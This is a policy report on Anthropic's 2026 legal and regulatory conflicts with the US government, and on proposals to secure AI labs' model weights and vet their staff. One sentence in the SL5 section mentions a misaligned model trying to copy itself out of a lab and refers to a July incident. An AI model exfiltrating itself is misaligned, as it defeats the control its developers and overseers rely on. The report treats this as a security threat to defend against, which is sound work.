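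In September, Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of supply-chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not," since the majority had upheld the exclusion on the ground that Anthropic did meet the definition. President George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the panel did not split along party lines.

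Her dissent was not a complete surprise, although she had joined Katsas and Rao in April in refusing to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. In that order, the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the department's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than leaving the military free to choose its AI suppliers during a war.

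### Replies to the rulings

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It argued that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It concluded that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can create an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage."

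AFPI's argument is the best case for the exclusion because it does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. A commander is in trouble if Claude refuses a lawful task, whatever the reason. But any supplier with something the military needs can decline to sell the next version, or set conditions on selling it. AFPI's reasoning would let the department treat this ordinary bargaining as a security risk whenever the product is important enough.

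Industry groups objected mainly to that breadth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had backed Anthropic in a joint brief in April. A week after the ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling and argued that it left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The argument has some merit, because a contractor can check its software for malicious code but cannot easily predict which contract demands the government will treat as essential.

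Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. Lin had read the 2010 statute much as Frazier recommends, by looking at what had worried the Senate committee, namely counterfeit parts and malicious code. Her reading does not automatically carry over to the 2018 law, which has its own history and uses the broader phrase "any person."

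Anthropic had far more outside supporters than the government did, though their number does not settle what a statute means. They included former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former service secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The support from rivals' employees is significant because their companies stood to gain from Anthropic's removal.

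### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

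Courts rarely grant such requests, but this one has a better chance than most. The full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because of that record. The court had apparently not decided whether to do so by November 20, when his article appeared.

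The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final ruling in August has made that appeal largely irrelevant, so the government would have to challenge that ruling as well to undo her decision.

### Which orders are in force

Because each court ruled on different actions, both decisions can operate at once:

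- The § 4713 exclusion is in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April and upheld it in September, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing does not lift it.
- The § 3252 designation is not. Lin blocked it in March. In August, she ruled that it should be set aside, and she refused to delay her permanent injunction even for seven days.
- Civilian agencies may not carry out Trump's directive. Lin's ruling does not oblige them to buy Claude, and any agency can still choose another model for ordinary reasons.
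- Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic has no effect. Lin ruled that he had no authority to impose it.

Lin's ruling therefore does little to get Claude back into the Defense Department and mainly protects Anthropic's other business. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported in April that defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep using it. The September ruling left that arrangement in place.

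Contractors may go further than the law requires, which could bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order. After the ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company whose engineers work on both military and civilian projects might find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on the military projects.

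The D.C. Circuit's reading could also matter outside the Pentagon, because other agency heads can use § 4713. An agency that Lin has barred from following Trump's directive could try to make its own finding about Anthropic, though after her ruling it would need reasons that did not look like more retaliation.

### The clearance and the authorizations

There is no public record of DCSA suspending or revoking Anthropic's facility clearance, or of officials withdrawing Claude's authorizations. Lin described both approvals in detail in August without mentioning that either had ended. The statutes Hegseth used deal with procurement, so a designation under them probably does not cancel a clearance by itself.

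The FedRAMP authorization is the most likely to have survived, since GSA would have had little reason to expand its discount for Claude in October without it. The IL4 and IL5 authorizations, which cover military data, are less certain to have survived. Even if they did, they are of little use, because the removal order took Anthropic off the department's purchasing lists and no military office may buy Claude.

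The clearance depends on whether Anthropic still has classified work, and the evidence is mixed. Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued to Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. News reports in April, which Lin cites, described the NSA starting to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing Claude.

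The government was also discussing wider uses of Mythos. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, and the White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use the model. Lin saw this as more evidence that officials did not really think Anthropic was a saboteur. The government offered no explanation. It may have concluded that Mythos was too useful for cybersecurity to give up, but that would be an odd reason to accept a risk it had called unacceptable six weeks earlier.

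### The move to other models

The removal order's 180-day period ended on September 1 with the work unfinished. The latest public figure is Michael's September estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Neither court prevented the move, because even Lin's injunction left the department free to change suppliers.

The remaining work may be harder to move than the first 90%. Contractors had built Claude into some of their products and used it to help create others. A contractor can replace a model that its product calls over a network, though it must then retest everything. It is much less clear what to do about software that Claude helped write. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such products. The associations described the early effects as "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray."

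Outside the department, the move away from Anthropic's models was quick at first and then partly reversed. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the first week, and Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks against them. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. After the March injunction, agencies could use Claude again, but there is no public count of how many went back.

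## Proposals to extend government security rules to whole AI labs

The security approvals held by Anthropic and other labs barely apply to the data centers where they train their models and store the weights. Several proposals from the past two years would change this.

The main worry is theft, because whoever copies a model's weights can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million in computing power, but the think tank RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief could run a model of that kind for less than a cent per 750 words.

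### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These range from guessing a password to bribing an employee or breaking in with guns. The researchers then sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

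| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login; staff get only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; outsiders review the lab's security |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat program |
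| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; the lab vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network; someone supervises everybody who goes near them |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Some of these measures are government rules that labs already know from selling to agencies. SL3 calls for the controls that contractors use to protect controlled unclassified information, SL4 for compliance with FedRAMP High, and SL5 for protection equal to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence.

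A lab with a FedRAMP High certification is still far from meeting RAND's SL4. The certification is one of about 40 items at that level, and it covers only one service, while RAND's levels apply to every system that holds the weights, including training clusters and research systems.

RAND said the levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state that had made the theft a top priority. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. A government that wrote SL4 or SL5 into law would have to choose between these views.

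### What SL5 would require of buildings and staff

In 2024, RAND thought that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of how a lab might do it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

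A lab that followed the draft would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Every computer on that network would sit in a room built to the standards that intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. These rooms have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

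The weights would be kept in a further enclosure inside this network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A thief who got past every other defense would still struggle to get a large model out. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the same limit would make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

The lab would also assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees would fill in a "Private SF-86," modeled on the form for government clearance applicants, and the lab would rescreen them every 13 to 18 months. Employees at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also report their travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

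With five levels of vetting, most employees should avoid the strictest. But the isolated network can be used only in the secure rooms, and only people at the top level may enter those without an escort. A researcher vetted at a lower level would need a top-level colleague present all day to work on the lab's best models. In practice, the lab would probably have to vet most of its core researchers at the top level or move them to other work.

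No government official approves any of this. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the rooms, and the top sensitivity level takes the place of a clearance. A lab could therefore adopt the rules without a sponsor or a contract, but it could also relax them whenever they became inconvenient. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a major state, because a company can use only sources lawfully open to it. They suggest labs may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

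They also treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defenses against it to later versions. That is a significant omission after July's Hugging Face incident, although many of the defenses against foreign spies would also help against such a model.

### How secure the labs are now

The public evidence on how secure the labs are consists mostly of outsiders' estimates. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. In 2026 the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier labs at roughly SL3. If both estimates were right, the labs have improved a good deal in two years but still could not keep out a determined state.

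An average also doesn't show the differences between labs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND also counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

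*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, using access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Being able to use a model is much less serious than having its weights, but the episode suggests that a lab's suppliers need as much attention as its own staff.

In their 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which looks optimistic given that estimate.

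### Clearances for the people who train models

Gekker and colleagues propose that the government help more AI companies get and keep facility clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) and the companies would develop training courses and standard policies, speed up paperwork, and increase the supply of qualified security officers. Cleared labs could bid on classified contracts and see classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them. But personnel clearances would still be tied to contracts, so most of the people who train a lab's commercial models would remain uncleared.

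Their other proposal is a clearance-like system for work that is not classified. Labs would limit access to weights and secret methods by tier, and the government would help vet people in the sensitive tiers. Officials might, for instance, check a candidate for ties to foreign intelligence services without issuing a formal clearance. Most technology companies now check little beyond criminal records and past employment. This proposal would probably do more for a lab's overall security than extra facility clearances, because it is based on what employees could steal from the lab rather than which government documents they need to read. However, the government would need clearer legal authority than it has now.

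The agenda cites North Korean operatives who obtained US technology jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Better identity checks should catch many such operatives. Cases like the engineer's are harder, because someone can pass a thorough check and start stealing years later. Gekker and colleagues therefore also want continuous monitoring, which employees may resent more than a single investigation.

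The experts behind the agenda ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities, which include better protection of the weights.

#### The objection from an international workforce

Critics can point out that frontier research depends on people who move between countries, many of whom could not or would not work under these rules. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people.

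A strong objection to requiring formal clearances across whole labs is that only US citizens can hold them. The objection is weaker against clearance-like vetting, which a lab could open to foreigners. Even then, people who had spent most of their lives abroad would be the hardest to vet well, and a nervous security officer might reject them for that reason.

If a lab protects its model weights well enough, fewer people need vetting. RAND recommends software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. Most of them could then do their jobs without the kind of access needed to steal the weights.

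This approach does not work for ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and notes that somebody can pass on an important insight in a brief conversation. A lab that guarded its methods as strictly as its weights would have to vet nearly every researcher. The objection is therefore manageable if the government mainly wants to stop the theft of weights, but much more serious if it also wants to keep the methods secret.

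The rules would also hurt a lab less if its rivals had to follow them. A researcher who dislikes reporting foreign contacts can easily move to a competitor that doesn't require it. If every American lab required it, researchers could avoid it only by leaving the field or the country, which fewer would do. It is hard to predict how many would leave, because no frontier lab is publicly known to have tried such rules on its whole research staff.

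### The defense act for fiscal year 2026

Congress has already ordered stricter security for AI that the Defense Department buys. The order is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which was enacted on December 18, 2025. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of these systems. The framework must prioritize the most capable AI, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers that handle classified, intelligence and key military work.

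The section applies to any company with a Defense Department contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. It covers much more of a lab than a FedRAMP assessment does, because it includes the weights, source code, training data and methods behind a model that the department acquires. If the department bought an ordinary commercial model, the secretary could arguably make the lab protect every copy of the weights, even one on a research system that no agency uses. The rules would not cover the lab's next model until the department acquired it.

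The section also might not cover a lab that supplies the department only through a cloud company, since Congress wrote it for companies that have their own agreement with the department. The department could fix this by requiring its contractors to pass the rules on to their suppliers. In the staffing provisions, Congress told the secretary to address insider threats in "the workforce of the Department of Defense" and did not expressly mention a lab's researchers.

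To make the framework binding on suppliers, the secretary must add it to the department's contracting regulations or "take other similar action." In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Crowell & Moring interprets the section as also bringing the framework into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the program the department uses to check contractors' security. A lab would then have to comply to win defense work.

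Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. The secretary only had to report on progress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The neighboring Section 1512 also gave the department 180 days to adopt its own policy on AI security, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*.

The framework could also be mild. Congress told the secretary to weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. This gives Hegseth a lot of say in how demanding the framework is. In his January memorandum, he treated security approvals mainly as obstacles.

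### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The White House announced dates for these commitments on December 3. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

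The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the minimum standards. They may just spend January getting to know the companies. But if they help write the standards, the companies could influence the rules through the auditors who will later apply them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. The question is still fair, because the companies hire the auditors themselves. FedRAMP deals with a similar problem by accepting assessments only from firms it recognizes.

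The Accord may do little to prevent the theft of model weights. The White House said the auditors would "monitor model safety," and an auditor could examine only how a model behaves, without checking who can copy the weights. The Accord's effect on theft depends largely on what the January standards include.

The Accord includes companies that accreditation currently leaves out. Anthropic signed it while excluded from defense contracts, and Meta was not among the eight companies in the May agreements for classified networks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

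### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

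An evaluator working inside a lab might see problems that a FedRAMP assessor never would, such as a dangerous ability in a model still in training. Unlike an auditor under the Accord, the evaluator would not be paid by the lab. It is less certain that they would also examine the lab's security, since testing a model's abilities is a different job from checking who can steal it.

Evaluators would also increase the number of people with inside access, which many security experts want labs to reduce. The government could vet its evaluators more thoroughly than a lab can vet its staff, but a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit an evaluator who moved between several labs.

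### Which measures a lab could refuse

As of early December 2026, a lab that wanted no federal business could legally ignore everything in this table.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it depend on federal business? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels and the SL5 draft | No, unless a law or contract adopts them | No |
| More facility clearances | Yes, for labs that hold one | Yes, on classified work |
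| Clearance-like vetting | No; it is a proposal | Not necessarily |
| Section 1513 | On the Defense Department now; on suppliers once it enters their contracts | Yes, on defense work |
| White House Accord | No; it is voluntary | No |
| SAFE AI Act | No; it is a draft | No, if it became law |

Section 1513 is the only new measure here that has become law, and it gives the government leverage only over labs that want defense contracts. In 2024, Belfield suggested letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they met security rules. This condition would affect every lab that trains frontier models in the United States, and it would be harder to avoid because a lab can give up federal customers much more easily than chips.

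*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a softer approach, in which labs could tell the government about the models they use internally in return for energy supplies and help with security. It also recommends that labs limit who can use these models, possibly according to security clearance.

Security rules tied to government sales work worst for models that a lab uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI takes over AI research, labs will get more value from using a frontier model themselves than from selling access to it. A lab might then keep its best model for its own research, and no agency would have a reason to accredit it.

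## What refusal costs a lab, and what government can order without accreditation

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic could give up that work, and the security rules that come with it, at little direct cost. It could lose much more if defense contractors and commercial customers followed the government's example. The government can also give a lab orders whether or not the lab does federal business. In June 2026, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its most powerful models for all customers worldwide.

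### What the contracts are worth

OpenAI won a defense agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each won one of the same size in July. Anthropic's covers two years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. That is about $183 million a day, so the whole agreement is worth at most slightly more than one day's revenue.

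The figure of less than 1% may leave out some government business, because the military got Claude mostly through other companies and Anthropic may count those sales as commercial. But even a share several times larger would still be small. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that Anthropic "still relies heavily on federal contracts," but gave no number, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the company's own figure.

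OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors investor newsletter that cites reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron. If the department had paid OpenAI the full $200 million in that one year, the payment would have been 1.5% of the company's revenue. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so it needed investors far more than it needed the department. The agreement is negligible for Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

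xAI is in a different position because SpaceX owns it. In its own share-offering documents, SpaceX called strong relationships with US agencies critical to its business, as Deccan Chronicle reported. It sells the government rocket launches and satellite services, which are worth far more than an AI contract. Officials who wanted something from xAI could threaten that business, though there is no public evidence that they have.

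### Customers who might follow the government

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it would lose an estimated 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the department if all the measures against it stayed in place and it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" in that case. The company had an incentive to make these estimates large, because it was asking the court to stop the harm.

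The table compares these losses with Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, about $67 billion a year. Anthropic did not say how many billions it meant, so the last row assumes $3 billion.

| What Anthropic would lose | Amount in a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 defense agreement | Up to $100 million | 0.15% |
| All contracts with government agencies | Less than about $670 million | Under 1% |
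| Business with agencies and defense contractors, by its own estimate | $3 billion (assumed) | 4.5% |

The share in the last row is a little low, because Anthropic earned less in the first half of 2026 than in the third quarter. But even a $3 billion loss would be much smaller than its sales growth over the year. That loss would also be 30 times what the defense agreement could bring in, so nearly all the financial pressure would come from parties other than the department.

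There is some evidence that other customers were ready to leave. Before Judge Lin blocked the measures in March, many defense contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it, and some of its investors were worried too. But these inquiries don't show that customers cancelled. The court's order named only one commercial loss, the partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year.

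Anthropic's later results suggest that the damage has been limited. Its revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while it was excluded from defense contracts. Mowshowitz thought this was slow for Anthropic but blamed factors other than the exclusion, such as stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of Fable's data-retention policy. Revenue might still have grown faster without the exclusion, and Lin's injunction had removed the measures most likely to frighten commercial customers.

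Anthropic nevertheless described government hostility as a serious risk in its prospectus, which became public on October 26. The company warned that the February ban and the supply-chain designation might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The company also said that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). These warnings are not forecasts, because companies list almost every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly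 300 pages.

Investors may give the government the most leverage. In May, they valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If worries about the government lowered that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose almost $10 billion on paper, about 48 times the full value of the defense agreement. On June 1, Anthropic took the first formal step toward selling shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The export order came eleven days later.

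Anthropic is better placed than most companies to withstand this pressure. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and public shareholders could not easily force it to settle its dispute with the government. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose a majority of the board. But Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if sales keep growing or investors keep supplying money. A long fight with the government could threaten both.

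### The June 2026 export order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with extra safeguards, and supplied Mythos, which lacks some of them, to a smaller group of customers. On June 12, 2026, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, which enforces most US export controls, ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals.

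Export controls restrict which sensitive goods, software and technology can go to foreigners. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export," so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It cut them off from a commercial model their company had built, in one day and without officials investigating any of them. Neither a FedRAMP certification nor a facility clearance would have let officials do this.

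Anthropic closed the models to Americans because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the order. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that officials had not ordered it to do so. A lab often doesn't know its users' citizenship. Many requests come from a customer's software, and the person behind a request could be a foreign engineer in Ohio or an American in Paris. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologized to its customers and said its other models would stay available.

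The order also created work for customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to find every internal tool that might send requests to either model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model. The firm also suggested checking which foreign employees could reach the models indirectly. It described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

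#### The dispute over the reasons

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the problem was narrow and that other labs' public models could already do the same things. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a flaw like this, no lab could release anything.

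Anthropic was judging its own product and stood to lose sales, so its account may be too generous. The government has not published its evidence. But in the company's favor, officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release and did not stop the release then. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process for this, based on technical facts.

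According to a Politico report that Bove cites, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and Amodei resisted. The government then issued the order, which did not require the company's consent.

#### The terms of release

The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June, it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Eighteen days after the letter, on June 30, Anthropic announced that it could restore both models to their usual customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

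Anthropic made several commitments in its announcement. It would:

- give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could look for weaknesses
- assign research teams to work on the government's security concerns
- develop a common way for the industry to score how serious a safeguard failure is, and a shared plan for responding, with companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google

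These are the company's public promises. If a written agreement exists, nobody has published it, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would break any legal duty by dropping them. The first promise is not entirely new, since the government had already tested Fable before its release, but Anthropic now knows the government is willing to pull a model if it dislikes the results.

The promises concern how models behave and who tests them. Anthropic announced no new protection for its weights and no vetting of its staff. It could still employ the same foreign researchers with the same access.

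The shutdown order put far more money at risk than the loss of Anthropic's defense agreement would have, though the shutdown's actual cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $127 million a day, if the reported growth rate is right. If the two models brought in a quarter of that and none of their users switched to another Claude model, Anthropic would have lost about $570 million in 18 days, nearly three times the full value of the defense agreement. The actual loss was probably lower, because many customers could switch.

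#### Legal doubts

The order's legality is uncertain, and no court is known to have ruled on it before the order ended. One doubt is about what Anthropic was exporting. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers sending items abroad and releasing "technology or source code" to foreigners in the United States. Fable's users receive its answers, but not its weights or code. The government could argue that some of the answers are controlled technology, or that the act gives it other powers over what US companies do for foreigners. Anthropic reported only that officials had cited "national security authorities," so outsiders can't tell which argument the officials relied on.

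It is also unclear whether the order covered permanent residents of the United States, whom export rules normally treat like citizens. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national" and mentioned no exception for permanent residents. If there was none, the order was unusually broad and would have affected many more of the company's researchers.

A lab would have trouble getting a quick answer from the courts. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary lawsuits that companies use to challenge federal agencies. A lab could still claim that an order violated the Constitution, for example because officials were punishing it for its opinions. Lin accepted a similar claim against the February ban in August. But a lawsuit takes months. A lab that ignored an export order in the meantime would risk heavy fines and criminal charges, so Anthropic had good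 reason to comply first and negotiate.

The government also has reasons to use such orders sparingly. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the order could have a "chilling effect" on research and push foreign customers toward models from their own countries. He expected a settlement within 48 hours and a repeat six weeks later. The settlement took much longer, and Reuters' account of the October prospectus mentions only the June order, though Anthropic warned that similar ones could follow. Linthicum's point about foreign customers is stronger, because a German bank that lost its AI model overnight after a letter from Washington would be wise to line up an alternative.

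### What the Defense Production Act permits

One of Hegseth's threats at the February 24 meeting was to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and make it supply Claude without its two bans. He never did so. Three days later, the president threatened more vaguely to "use the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if Anthropic was not helpful while agencies moved to other suppliers.

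Most powers in the Defense Production Act of 1950 expire unless Congress periodically renews them. The best-known one lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defense and fill it before its other orders. The Defense Department routinely uses this power to get parts and materials, and the government still pays for what it orders. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include data centers.

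The act probably would have worked better against Anthropic's contract terms than against its model's training. The two bans existed only in the contract, so officials could have ordered Claude Gov without them and left the model unchanged. Anthropic could have objected that the act's regulations normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that Anthropic's terms weren't regular, since it already gave military users looser ones than everyone else. The regulations also allow the Commerce Department to override the exception.

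An order to retrain Claude so that it refused less would be much harder to defend. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model that does not exist yet seems to fit that description. Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to train different values into a model would violate its freedom of speech. Courts have not settled this question. Officials would also have trouble telling whether unwilling researchers had retrained the model well.

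The threat to use the act was also hard to reconcile with the supply-chain designation. Lin pointed out that using it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. A government could consistently consider a product essential and its supplier unreliable, but it would then want more control over the supplier, and Hegseth chose to remove Anthropic instead.

The act also lets the government collect information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used this power to order developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, safety tests and how they protected their weights. The order applied even to companies that sold nothing to the government, so it covered the research systems that FedRAMP assessors normally leave out. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A future president could probably issue a similar order without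 waiting for Congress, as long as the act's powers had not lapsed. But reports from a lab are much weaker than an inspection, and the order set no minimum level of security.

The table compares what these orders can do to a lab that does not want federal business.

| | Security | Personnel | Model versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from federal contracts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless other customers follow the government |
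| Export-control order | No direct requirement, but a lab may offer changes to get the order lifted | Can cut foreign employees off from a model | Can take a version away from foreigners, and in practice from everyone |
| Defense Production Act order to supply | Nothing | Nothing | Can probably require the sale of an existing version; doubtful for retraining |
| Defense Production Act demand for information | Can make a lab describe its safeguards | Could perhaps cover who has access | Can make a lab report on training and test results |

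### Regulation, customer choice or dependence

#### Soft nationalization

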